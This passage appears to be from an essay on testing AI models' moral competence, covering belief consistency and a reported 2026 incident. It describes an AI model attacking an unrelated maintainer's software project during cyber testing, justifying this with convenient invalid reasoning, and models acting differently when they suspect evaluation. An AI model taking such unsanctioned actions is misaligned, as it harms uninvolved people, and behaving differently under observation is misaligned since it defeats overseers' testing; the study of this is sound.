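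1 − c ≤ (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)

A model that gives each of Singer's two premises a probability of 90 per cent should give his conclusion at least 80 per cent. If it gives the conclusion 20 per cent, its probabilities are inconsistent. With six premises at 90 per cent, the minimum would be only 40 per cent, so short arguments make better tests.

Inconsistent answers might not reflect stable beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. A model might accept Singer's first premise when answering as a utilitarian, then reject his conclusion when answering as a defender of personal freedom. We would need to ask each question several times, in different words, to find out whether the model's answers were stable enough to show a conflict between its beliefs.

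After that, we could show the model the whole argument and ask which claim it would give up, much as Socrates did with Polemarchus. No gold label can settle which answer is best. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* similarly proposes testing structural conditions for moral competence before anyone decides which values a model should have. But consistency is only a minimum, since someone can hold abhorrent views consistently, as Hare's fanatic did.

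### Judging an action and taking it

A model might have consistent moral beliefs and still not act on them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

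Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They gave the model more and more information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then either let it continue with its task or asked it about the attack. With more information, the model more often answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued with the task, it attacked just as often. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said attacking would do harm.

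In the runs where they attacked, the models explicitly considered possible harm only 11 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on the model, which doesn't establish that they knew the action was wrong and did it anyway. Often they don't seem to have thought about harm, whereas a direct question or a benchmark item about harm prompts them to. The size of the gap also depended on the wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

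Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid justifications that Järviniemi and colleagues identified favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which was convenient for finishing the task. A model could therefore label this inference Uncertain in a benchmark and still rely on it during a long task, so a high score on short questions may not support even the modest claim that the model deduces correctly in long tasks.

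Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't test this explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the original test gave the model internet access and switched off its usual cyber safeguards. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, but the conditions were too unusual for that figure to estimate how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

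Tests of conduct have a validity problem too, because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it was too aware that the situation was simulated. Claude Opus 5.5, the one model that didn't show the gap, also seemed more aware that someone might be evaluating its behaviour. If that awareness partly explains the result, the gap might appear when the model doesn't suspect an evaluation.
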